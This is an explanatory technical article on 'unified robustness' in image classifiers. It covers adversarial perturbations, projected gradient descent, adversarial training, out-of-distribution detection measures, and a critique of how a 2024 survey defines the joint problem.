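# Unified robustness: one classifier that withstands adversarial in-distribution inputs and rejects clean out-of-distribution inputs

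## What problem is unified robustness meant to solve?

Unified robustness is a goal for machine-learning classifiers, mostly those that sort images. A classifier that meets it correctly labels an image of a known class even after an attacker has altered the image slightly, and rejects an unaltered image that belongs to none of its classes. Researchers worked on these two abilities for years in largely separate fields, and the term covering both dates only from 2024.

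An ordinary classifier can neither withstand adversarial inputs nor reject out-of-distribution ones. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. A neural network trained on 50,000 of these photographs turns each new image into ten numbers called logits, one per class, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. The network has no output for "none of these", so it labels a photograph of a teapot as a cat, a ship or one of the other eight classes.

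Most networks also convert the logits into shares that add up to one, by means of the softmax function. For logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the share of class $k$ is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first logit to 6 increases its share to 99%. The largest share, called the softmax confidence, is an unreliable estimate of the chance that the label is right, because the exponential turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty. The shares also depend only on those differences, so logits of −3, −8 and −9 give the first class 99% too, even though such low logits indicate little evidence for any class.

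### Two ways to be confidently wrong

An in-distribution (ID) input is an image from the same source as the training data, showing one of the known classes. A clean input is one that no attacker has altered. A good classifier rarely errs on clean ID inputs, but an attacker can very easily make it err by altering them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered photographs by amounts too small for a person to see and changed the labels that GoogLeNet, a Google image network, gave them. In the best-known case, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the network labels an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon". On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their one-step attack made one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

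They treat a logit as a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. The attacker adds a small amount ε to every pixel whose weight is positive and subtracts ε from every pixel whose weight is negative. These changes all raise the sum, by a total of $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 8/255 and $m$ is 0.05, the sum rises by about 4.8, which is more than the shift of 4 that took the softmax example from 67% to 99%. Random noise of the same size moves the sum much less because its effects mostly cancel. To produce the larger shift, someone, or some procedure, has to choose the direction of each pixel's change.

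The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A budget of 8/255 means the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An adversarial ID input is an ID image altered within the budget so that the classifier mislabels it.

A classifier can also fail without an attacker, by confidently assigning a class to an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which here means an input whose true class is not one the classifier can predict. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports this failure in a digit classifier that misclassified only 1.69% of its test digits. Its mean confidence was 91% on random noise and 92% on letters of the alphabet in various typefaces. A CIFAR-10 classifier did somewhat better on photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes,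 but its mean confidence was still high, at 72%.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents images that no human could recognise but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. The paper used evolutionary algorithms and gradient methods to search for these images, so they are poor evidence about clean OOD inputs, which turn up by accident.

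### Refusing an input: score and threshold

Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that the misleading number had a use. The confidence on an unfamiliar image may be high, but it tends to be lower than the confidence on a familiar one. So they compared confidences with each other and stopped reading them as probabilities. The result is the simplest OOD score, the maximum softmax probability:

$$s(x)=\max_k p_k(x),\qquad \text{accept } x \text{ if } s(x)>\tau,\ \text{ otherwise refuse it}$$

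A high score marks an image as familiar. The operator chooses the threshold τ, usually by picking a value that lets nearly all clean ID images through. With τ at 0.8, the image with shares of 67%, 24% and 9% would go to a human or a fallback, and the image with 99% would get its label. The method is a post-hoc detector, meaning it works on an existing network without retraining. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and, five years after their paper, still describes this baseline as hard to beat.

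The same threshold also catches some adversarial ID inputs. An attacker who stops as soon as the label flips leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low. But an attacker who knows about the threshold keeps altering the image until the network is highly confident in the wrong class. The 97.6% confidence on misread digits shows how little an undefended network resists this, so adversarial inputs need a separate defense.

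### Projected gradient descent

The usual remedy begins with a strong attack. A classifier's loss measures how badly it did on an image whose true label is known. The common cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the share that the true class received, so a share of 67% gives a loss of 0.4 and a share of 1% gives 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker with access to the network adjusts the image's pixels to raise it.

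Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for many small steps, a procedure named projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Keep only its sign: plus where a brighter pixel would raise the loss, minus where a darker one would.
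3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget: any pixel that now lies more than ε from its original value returns to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the weights and $y$ for the true label,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, ε is 8 and α is 2, and the random start puts the pixel at 105. If the gradient's sign is positive, the first step raises the value to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. The value stays at 108 until the gradient's sign becomes negative. A further clip keeps every pixel between 0 and 255 because the result must still be a valid image, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

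PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget, but Mądry and colleagues had evidence that it comes close. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From these experiments, they conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would probably not do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

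### Adversarial training

With a strong attack in hand, the defence is to train on its output. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the perturbation δ, of norm at most ε, that most increases the loss on the image $x$. The outer part finds the weights θ that minimize this worst-case loss on average over the training distribution $D$. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights as though the attacked images were the training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so the shortcut again rests on experiments, in which the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

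For CIFAR-10 the team trained with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8. The resulting network was 87.3% accurate on clean test images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, about eight points higher. Adversarial training also took more computing time, because every weight update needed seven extra gradient computations. Others have improved on these 2017 figures, but adversarial training remained the standard defence that later work on unified robustness built on or was compared with.

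Every term in the formula contains a label $y$ from the known list. A teapot has no such label, so it cannot appear in the sum, and the objective does not reward the network for low confidence on teapots. The softmax threshold is meant to reject inputs like teapots, but it does not correct wrong labels.

### Three measures

Robust accuracy is the share of ID test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. If it labels nine of ten clean images correctly but only five after the attack, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. The figure means little unless the attack is named, since the same network's robust accuracy fell from 56.1% to 45.8% when the attack changed. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because a better attack can only lower it.

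FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the evaluator sets the threshold τ to accept 95% of clean ID inputs, so lower is better. With twenty ID images, for example, the system must accept nineteen. If three of ten OOD images also score above τ, FPR95 is 30%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen OOD input. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax score reached an AUROC of 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against the scene photographs and 0.85 for digits against typeface letters.

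The last two measures can give rather different impressions. In the five-image example, the AUROC is 0.83, but a system that has to accept all three ID images needs a threshold below 0.6. It then also accepts the OOD image that scored 0.7, which is half of the OOD images.

### A name for the joint problem

By the early 2020s, each failure had its own literature, benchmarks and measures. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) surveyed the overlap in *Out-of-Distribution Data*. They found that most existing work operated "in silos", on one problem or the other, and they sorted the exceptions into two groups. The first, robust OOD detection, deals with attacks on the refusal step. The second, for which they introduced the term "unified robustness", contains methods that handle both attacks on the classifier and clean OOD inputs. Most methods in this second group had previously been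 described as something else, such as data augmentation, self-supervised learning or uncertainty estimation.

The survey first appeared in April 2024, and a revised version, *Out-of-Distribution Data*, was published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in March 2025. Karunanayake's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Perspectives on Deep Neural Network Robustness*, starts from the survey and then treats the two problems in turn. Other researchers have also paired the two problems. *A Study of Techniques for Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Examples*, a thesis from Dalhousie University, requires a network to withstand adversarial perturbations, "gracefully refuse to operate on OOD examples", and adapt to ordinary changes in its inputs. *Towards Robust Deep Learning* (2025), from Delft, identifies adversarial and OOD inputs as the two main threats to networks in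 safety-critical use.

The survey's most concrete example is driving. If someone puts confusing marks on a road sign, the car should still read the sign correctly. If an object that never occurred in the training data lies in the road, the car should alert the driver and hand over control. Both images reach the same network through the same camera, without a label to distinguish them. The example is looser than the formal problem, which limits changes to 8 per pixel value, because marks painted on a sign can exceed that limit. The accident that Karunanayake and colleagues cite fits even less well. In May 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. In their account, the vision system had mistaken the white side of the trailer for bright sky. They call this a natural adversarial example, but nobody had altered the trailer, and a trailer is hardly an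 unknown kind of object to a driving system. The accident looks more like an ordinary mistake on a clean image, which neither half of unified robustness is meant to prevent.

Karunanayake and colleagues argue that one defence should handle both adversarial in-distribution inputs and clean out-of-distribution inputs because a single mechanism is simpler to build than two, uses less computation, is easier to maintain, and makes decisions that are easier to explain to a regulator. They appeal to "economy of mechanism", an old principle of security engineering that the smallest design is the easiest to secure. They argue for these benefits, but their survey doesn't report measurements comparing the running time, memory use or maintenance work of a unified system with that of two separate ones.

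The claim about computation is the weakest, because it depends on which second mechanism the unified method replaces. Maximum softmax probability adds almost no computation, since the network already calculates those probabilities, and anyone can add it to an adversarially trained classifier. The unified defence sketched in the survey is itself such a pair, an OOD detector followed by an adversarially trained classifier. A unified method that needs a longer or more delicate training run might well require more computation than the pair.

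A more interesting reason is that attacked images and unfamiliar images both depart from the training distribution, so a network that models this distribution better might improve on both. Karunanayake and colleagues write only that the two kinds of input "may share similarities". However, a method has to make the network insensitive to attacks but sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. The network should still classify an attacked image of a cat as a cat, while rejecting an image of a teapot if it was not trained on teapots.

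The survey describes PixMix, a method that blends training images with fractals and other intricate patterns. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, PixMix lowered the error under PGD by 3.9 percentage points and raised the AUROC for OOD detection by 11.6 points, compared with ordinary random cropping and flipping. Adding a training task in which the network predicts how far an image has been rotated lowered the error under PGD by 5.6 points and raised the AUROC by 4.8 points. So a single change to training can help with both problems. But each comparison is with a plain baseline, so these results do not show whether one joint method beats two specialised ones. A model can also improve on both measures without being robust on both. In the survey's summary of results, PixMix has an AUROC of 97% but an error under PGD of 82.1%, at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the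 one that Mądry and colleagues used.

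## What exactly must the model do?

Karunanayake and colleagues define unified robustness with two functions. The classifier $f$ gives an image its label, and the detector $g$ gives 1 if the image is familiar and 0 if it is not. Equation 8 in their survey places one condition on each:

$$\begin{cases}\forall\,\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon:\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x)\\[6pt] g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\in D_{\text{in}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\end{cases}$$

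$D_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution the training data is drawn from, and $p$ is the norm. When $p=\infty$, ε limits how much each pixel can change. The survey defines adversarial robustness by the condition on $f$ and an OOD detector by the condition on $g$. Most of the formula's gaps arise because nothing in it connects $f$ and $g$.

The survey's prose is more demanding. It gives the objective as accurate predictions on clean and adversarial ID inputs, together with rejection of clean OOD inputs. That makes four kinds of input:

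| | ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | accept, with the correct label | reject |
| **Adversarial** | accept, with the correct label of the original image | |

One cell is empty because Karunanayake and colleagues leave altered OOD inputs to the neighbouring field of robust OOD detection.

### A stable label can be wrong

The condition on $f$ compares the classifier's label for an altered image with its label for the original, not with the true class. A classifier that labels every image "ship" never changes its label, so no attacker can make it violate the condition. Paired with a perfect detector, it satisfies Equation 8. Yet it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images, because the dataset's ten classes are equally common.

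This is a known problem with definitions of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions, in which $x'$ is the altered image and $c$ is the function that gives an image's true class. The attack succeeds under "prediction change" if $f(x')\neq f(x)$, under "corrupted instance" if $f(x')\neq c(x)$, and under "error region" if $f(x')\neq c(x')$. Equation 8 uses prediction change. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines robustness to prediction change only for classifiers that are not constant. That excludes the classifier that always answers "ship", but not one that answers "ship" for all but a handful of images.

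The survey's description fits the corrupted-instance definition, under which an altered image of a cat should keep the original's label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) also adopts this definition, because success under the error-region definition is usually impossible to measure without labels for the altered images. The corrupted-instance definition assumes that the attacker cannot, within the budget, turn an image of a cat into one that really shows a dog, which seems safe at 8/255.

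Requiring $f(x+\delta)=c(x)$ for every allowed δ closes this gap. The requirement covers the clean image, since δ = 0 is always allowed, and also guarantees a stable label.

The formula also doesn't specify which images $x$ it covers. It has to be restricted to ID images, because applying it to every possible image would force them all to share one label. With a budget of 8 per pixel value, any two images are at most 32 steps apart, and no step could change the label. Even with the restriction, two ID images of different classes must differ by more than 16 in at least one pixel value, or an image halfway between them would need both labels. Photographs of different things nearly always differ by far more than that.

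### A system can refuse an attacked cat

In Equation 8, Karunanayake and colleagues apply $g$ only to the clean input $x$, whereas their formula for robust OOD detection applies it to $x+\delta$. A system can therefore accept a clean photograph of a cat, reject every altered version of it, and still satisfy Equation 8, provided that its unused label for each altered version remains "cat".

The table below uses invented numbers for a classifier whose OOD score is its softmax confidence, with a threshold of 0.8. The last three columns show whether each outcome is acceptable under Equation 8, under a rule that allows either the correct label or a rejection on altered images, and under a rule that allows only the correct label.

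| Version of the cat photograph | Share for "cat" | Share for "dog" | Output | Equation 8 | Correct label or rejection | Correct label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.93 | 0.04 | "cat" | yes | yes | yes |
| Altered, A | 0.58 | 0.37 | rejection | yes | yes | no |
| Altered, B | 0.42 | 0.54 | rejection | no | yes | no |
| Altered, C | 0.06 | 0.91 | "dog" | no | no | no |

Versions A and B both output a rejection, so a user could not tell them apart. Equation 8 permits A and forbids B because of a label that the system never shows anyone. Suppose a clean photograph of a teapot gets a top share of 0.62, and the system correctly rejects it. If an attacker raises that share to 0.95, the system accepts the teapot as one of its known classes, such as a ship. This breaks none of the three rules because the case falls in the empty cell.

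Counting the altered cat as a member of $D_{\text{in}}$, so that $g$ must accept it, does not fix the formula. The cat is a member if membership depends on an image's true class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, uses that rule, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class. But if $x$ may be an altered image, $g$ must also reject the altered teapot, a case the survey expressly excludes. Excluding that case requires $x$ to be a clean image, and the formula then does not require $g$ to accept the altered cat.

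### The repaired condition

It helps to define the requirement on what the user receives. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) describes a classifier with rejection as one function whose output is either a class or the symbol ⊥, for "no answer". Let $h(x)$ equal $f(x)$ when $g(x)=1$, and ⊥ when $g(x)=0$. The survey's prose then becomes

$$\begin{aligned}h(x+\delta)&=y &&\text{for every ID image } x \text{ of true class } y \text{ and every } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\\ h(x)&=\bot &&\text{for every clean OOD image } x.\end{aligned}$$

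The system must accept every ID image and label it correctly under every allowed change, and it must reject every clean OOD image. This requirement corrects Equation 8 and does not appear in the survey. It rules out the constant classifier and all three altered versions in the table. Both conditions can hold only if no clean OOD image lies within ε of an ID image, because otherwise the system would have to both accept and reject the same image.

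The repaired condition is much stricter than robust accuracy. With softmax confidence as the score and a threshold τ of at least 0.5, the line for ID images reduces to

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ p_y(x+\delta)>\tau,$$

because a share above one half must be the largest. At τ = 0.8 the cross-entropy loss therefore has to stay below 0.22 however the attacker alters the image. For a correct label alone, the true class needs only the largest share. With ten classes that share can be barely above 10%, which is a loss of almost 2.3. A network could thus have respectable robust accuracy and still reject most of the attacked images that it labels correctly.

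No real system will meet the condition on every image. The threshold used for FPR95 rejects 5% of clean ID images by design, so evaluators have to measure the share of test images on which the condition holds.

The repair also widens the set of attacks that unified robustness covers. Karunanayake and colleagues classify attacks by target, assigning attacks on the label to unified robustness and attacks that get a familiar image rejected to robust OOD detection. A condition on every allowed δ covers both, so Version A is a failure even if the attacker wanted only a rejection. This seems right for the car in the survey's example, since a vandal who can make it hand over control at every marked sign has done real damage.

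A reasonable objection to the repaired condition is that a rejection is usually less harmful than a wrong label. The condition counts versions B and C as equal failures, although C is clearly worse. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* allows a defence to reject altered inputs, but requires correct labels on clean ones so that a system cannot pass by rejecting everything. This is the middle rule in the table. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a similar attitude in research on failure detection, where a system should not be penalised for rejecting an image that it would have mislabelled. It is better to report rejections and wrong labels separately. If rejections counted as successes, a system could pass by rejecting every altered image, without classifying any of them.

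### The looser reading: detect both

Karunanayake and colleagues also apply the term to methods that "detect both OOD and adversarial inputs following the same approach". Under this definition, the model should reject an adversarial image of a cat, so one cell of the table changes from "accept" to "reject". No system can satisfy both definitions, because they require opposite outputs for the same image.

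The survey's summary of results mixes detecting adversarial inputs with classifying them correctly. It lists sixteen methods, and for the seven in its score-based group it gives AUROC or a similar detection measure as the result on adversarial inputs. A linear detector by Gorbett and colleagues has an AUROC of 99.28%, while the rotation-prediction training of Hendrycks and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 50.4%. The first number measures how well a detector separates attacked images from clean ones, and the second how often a classifier labels attacked images correctly, so they can't be meaningfully compared. The list also includes RegMixup, which trains on blends of two images, although the survey notes that Pinto and colleagues evaluated it on corrupted images and never on adversarial ones.

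Karunanayake and colleagues add that some of these detectors handle the two kinds of input with "different sets of parameters", such as different weights or thresholds. This weakens the claim to be unified, because the operator does not know whether the next image will be attacked or unfamiliar and so cannot choose the right settings in advance. Running both versions side by side would solve that, but if each rejects 5% of clean ID images, the pair rejects between 5% and 10%.

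### What counts as a single model?

The survey refers to a "single technique" and a "single approach", but Equation 8 does not specify what must be single. It allows $f$ and $g$ to come from two networks with nothing in common.

The strictest meaning of "one classifier" is one network whose single set of weights produces both the label and the rejection score. An adversarially trained classifier with a softmax threshold qualifies, even if it was never trained to reject anything. Another meaning is one training run, with a single objective for both abilities. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) come close to this in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*. Their encoder turns an attacked image into a compact set of features, which three other parts of the network use to predict the class, reconstruct the clean image, and predict how far the image has been rotated. They train all of these parts together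 on the sum of the three losses, but add the component that rejects inputs only after training.

The loosest meaning is one pipeline, such as the pairing of a detector with an adversarially trained classifier in the survey by Karunanayake and colleagues. They explain that an attack on this pair fails if the detector discards the altered image or the classifier labels it correctly. This "correct label or rejection" rule counts a discarded image as a success, which departs from their stated objective of accurate predictions on adversarial ID inputs.

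The repaired condition does not depend on the number of networks, because $h$ describes only the output. The number does matter for the advantages that the survey claims, since saving computation requires a shared network and any benefit from learning the two abilities together requires a shared training run. A pipeline of separate parts may behave as required without offering either advantage.

### Open-set recognition

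Unified robustness is easily confused with two older goals, open-set recognition and OOD detection. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and flag images of unknown ones, which is the top row of the four-cell table. A classifier with an ideal OOD detector, as Zhang and colleagues define it, does the same. The two older goals differ mostly in how researchers test them. Researchers on open-set recognition often split one dataset, for example by training on six classes of CIFAR-10 and using the other four as unknowns, so that known and unknown images come from the same source. Work on OOD detection also uses images from quite different sources, such as digits or textures.

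OpenMax, a standard open-set method, adds an "unknown" class to the classifier. As Shao and colleagues describe it, the method gives each known class $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which falls as the image's features get further from the average for that class. It multiplies the logit $l_i$ by $w_i$ and moves the remainder to the unknown class:

$$\hat l_i=l_i w_i,\qquad \hat l_{\text{unknown}}=\sum_i l_i(1-w_i)$$

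Suppose the logits are 6, 1 and 0. The first class has a weight of 0.3 because the image is far from its typical members, and the others have a weight of 1. Multiplying each logit by its weight gives 1.8, 1 and 0, and the unknown class gets the 4.2 removed from the first logit. Softmax then gives the unknown class a probability of 87%.

None of this protects against an attacker. Shao and colleagues trained an ordinary network on six CIFAR-10 classes and added OpenMax. On clean images, it labelled 96.0% of the known classes correctly and separated known from unknown with an AUROC of 81.2%. When they altered all the test images with a one-step attack, accuracy fell to 31.8% and AUROC fell to 51.5%, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. Their proposed network kept accuracy at 88.2% and AUROC at 79.1% under that attack, but these fell to 74.2% and 70.6% under five steps of PGD. Because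 they attacked the unknown images as well as the known ones, their goal also covers adversarial out-of-distribution inputs, which unified robustness leaves out.

### Full-spectrum OOD detection

The other neighbouring problem concerns ordinary changes in appearance. An image can differ from the training data by showing a new class (semantic shift) or by showing a known class in an unfamiliar way (covariate shift), such as in fog, through a different camera, or as a drawing instead of a photograph. Some earlier work on OOD detection aimed to reject covariate-shifted images, a practice *ImageNet-OOD* traces to a 2020 method called Generalized ODIN. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argued that this contradicts the main purpose of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. In their version of the task, a detector should reject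 new classes and accept known ones despite changes of style.

In one of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks, a model learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single source. It should then accept chest X-rays from other hospitals and machines, but reject CT scans and X-rays of bones. In another benchmark, a network trained on handwritten digits should accept house numbers photographed in the street, but reject images of letters and clothes. On the digit benchmark, they found that a leading detector's scores completely failed to separate the images it should accept from those it should reject.

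Zhang and colleagues later repeated the exercise on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. They added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the test set. For unknown images that resemble the known classes, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detectors apparently reacted to unfamiliar style as well as unfamiliar class.

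Like unified robustness, full-spectrum detection requires a model to tolerate changes to known things and reject unknown things. But a full-spectrum benchmark uses a fixed set of altered images, which its makers chose without looking at the model under test. A model that handles nine of ten foggy cat images correctly scores 90% on them. In unified robustness, an attacker searches for the worst change to each image, and the model fails on that image if even one change the attacker finds within the budget causes an error. Karunanayake and colleagues point out that nobody had tested the full-spectrum methods against such an attacker.

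They conclude that unified defence addresses the broader problem and can "mitigate all forms of distributional shifts". Their Equation 8 does not support this, because it covers only changes within ε. Adding fog to the cat image or redrawing the cat in pencil changes many pixel values by far more than 8. A model could withstand every perturbation within ε and still reject the cat in fog or call it a dog.

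## Why are adversarial out-of-distribution inputs left out?

Unified robustness does not cover images of unknown classes that an attacker has altered, such as a teapot changed until the system accepts it as a ship. Karunanayake and colleagues leave such images to robust OOD detection, in which the attacker targets the rejection step. They barely argue for this division, although an attacker who can alter images of known classes can also alter images of unknown ones.

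### What an attacker can aim at

| Starting image | What the attacker changes | Result if the attack works | Where the survey puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, a cat | raises the classifier's loss | the system labels the cat "dog" | unified robustness |
| OOD, a teapot | raises the OOD score above the threshold | the system accepts the teapot as a ship | robust OOD detection |
| ID, a cat | lowers the OOD score below the threshold | the system rejects the cat | robust OOD detection |

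*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the two attacks on the rejection step with a driving system. In an outlier attack, someone alters an image of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it. The classifier then labels it a stop sign, and the car takes the wrong action. In an inlier attack, someone alters an image of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it, and the car does not act on the sign.

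Both attacks move the OOD score $s$, in opposite directions. A detector withstands them at budget ε if a single threshold τ satisfies

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}s(x_{\text{in}}+\delta)\;>\;\tau\;\ge\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}s(x_{\text{out}}+\delta)$$

for every ID image $x_{\text{in}}$ and every OOD image $x_{\text{out}}$. Suppose a cat scores 0.9, a teapot scores 0.6, and an attacker can shift either score by 0.2. If the attacker alters only the teapot, its score rises to 0.8, and a threshold of 0.85 still separates the two. If the attacker alters both, the cat falls to 0.7 while the teapot rises to 0.8, and no threshold works.

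The repaired condition for unified robustness already forbids the inlier attack, so the outlier attack is the real gap.

### Reconstructing the reasons

Karunanayake and colleagues do not justify leaving out adversarial out-of-distribution inputs, so a reader has to infer the reasons. They make some of the points below, including the loss of accuracy and the weakness of a small budget, but do not present them as reasons for the exclusion.

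Attackers may have different goals for the two kinds of input. Someone who alters an in-distribution input wants the classifier to mislabel something it knows, while someone who alters an out-of-distribution input wants the classifier to accept something it should reject. A team building a road-sign classifier could reasonably worry about vandalised signs and assume that unfamiliar objects appear only by accident. But this depends entirely on the deployment, so it doesn't justify excluding adversarial out-of-distribution inputs from a general definition.

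The attacks also use different gradients. An attack on the label raises a loss computed from the true class, but a teapot has no true class on the classifier's list. An attack on the rejection step uses the gradient of the OOD score. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested both attacks on the open-set defence of Shao and colleagues, altering CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255. Attacking the classifier reduced its accuracy to 41.9% but left the detector with an AUROC of 0.813. Attacking the detector reduced the AUROC to 0.544 and left the accuracy at 77.7%.

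Chen and colleagues found the same separation when they attacked the label. They altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 to change the label, and nine detectors rejected between 4% and 13% of the altered images, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean ID images. An attack on the label therefore hardly affects the rejection step, so testing a defence against one attack doesn't show whether it withstands the other. This is a good reason to use separate names and tests, but not to drop one of the tests.

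Training against altered outliers costs more. ALOE, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, shows where the cost arises. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big[H(u,p(x+\delta))\big]$$

The left-hand term is ordinary adversarial training. The right-hand term uses images from an auxiliary set of outliers, $D_{\text{aux}}$, and $H(u,p)$ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over classes, $u$, and the network's predicted distribution, $p$. PGD searches for the change to each outlier that moves $p$ furthest from uniform, and training then pushes $p$ back towards uniform. Without the inner maximum, the right-hand term is plain outlier exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on unaltered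 outliers.

Each training step in their experiments used 64 ID images and 128 outliers, so attacking the outliers too triples the number of images that PGD must alter. Adversarial training already lowers clean accuracy, and Karunanayake and colleagues also warn that adding OOD images to it may lower clean accuracy further.

A two-dimensional toy problem in the paper by Azizmalayeri and colleagues shows how robustness to attacks on out-of-distribution inputs can conflict with robustness to attacks on in-distribution (ID) inputs. When they attacked only the outliers during training, the boundary tightened around the ID points near those outliers. This helped slightly against outliers, but smaller perturbations could then make the model reject those ID points.

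Attacking the outliers in training takes more computation, but it did not consistently harm the rejection of clean OOD images, at least with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Chen and colleagues compared ALOE, which attacks both the ID images and the outliers, with a variant that attacks only the ID images. On CIFAR-10, ALOE accepted fewer clean OOD images, with an FPR95 of 5.5% against 10.5%. On CIFAR-100, it accepted slightly more, at 62.0% against 60.0%.

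### What does a small budget mean for a teapot?

For an ID image, the small budget ensures that the altered cat is still a cat, so "cat" is still the right answer. For an OOD image, the right answer is rejection, and it stays right through far larger changes. The attacker may repaint the teapot, photograph it from another angle or replace it with a kettle, as long as the result does not show a known class. Karunanayake and colleagues note that attackers can modify OOD inputs without any limit on the norm, and that adversarial training around each outlier offers little defence against this.

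Their survey describes an attack of this kind by Yoon and colleagues, who searched over geometric changes, colour changes and newly generated images for the OOD inputs that a detector scored as most in-distribution. ATOM, a detector built to withstand small changes, had an AUROC of only 69.35% on the resulting images. Nguyen and colleagues had already shown, by evolving unrecognisable pictures, that a search without a budget can succeed.

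A research group might therefore decline to certify robustness around each teapot because an attacker can simply leave that neighbourhood. But the same observation weakens the case for the exclusion. An altered teapot is still an OOD input, since its true class is none of the known ones, and a system that rejected every OOD image would reject it too. The word "clean" narrows the requirement only to images chosen without looking at the model. Unified robustness thus requires worst-case performance on known classes and average performance on unknown ones. That may be a sensible compromise, but it is a decision about which risks matter and does not follow from the mathematics.

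### How badly do ordinary detectors fail?

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, attacked six detectors attached to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their attacker knew the whole system, could change each pixel value by 8, and wanted the altered OOD image to pass the detector and receive a particular label. With an ordinarily trained classifier and the threshold used for FPR95, the detectors accepted between 82.5% and 100% of altered ImageNet photographs. All six accepted more than 97% of altered photographs collected from the internet.

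The attack's success depended on the starting image. One detector used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, taking their usual spread into account. It accepted 97.3% of the altered internet photographs but none of the altered images of random noise. An attacker who can choose the starting image would therefore avoid noise.

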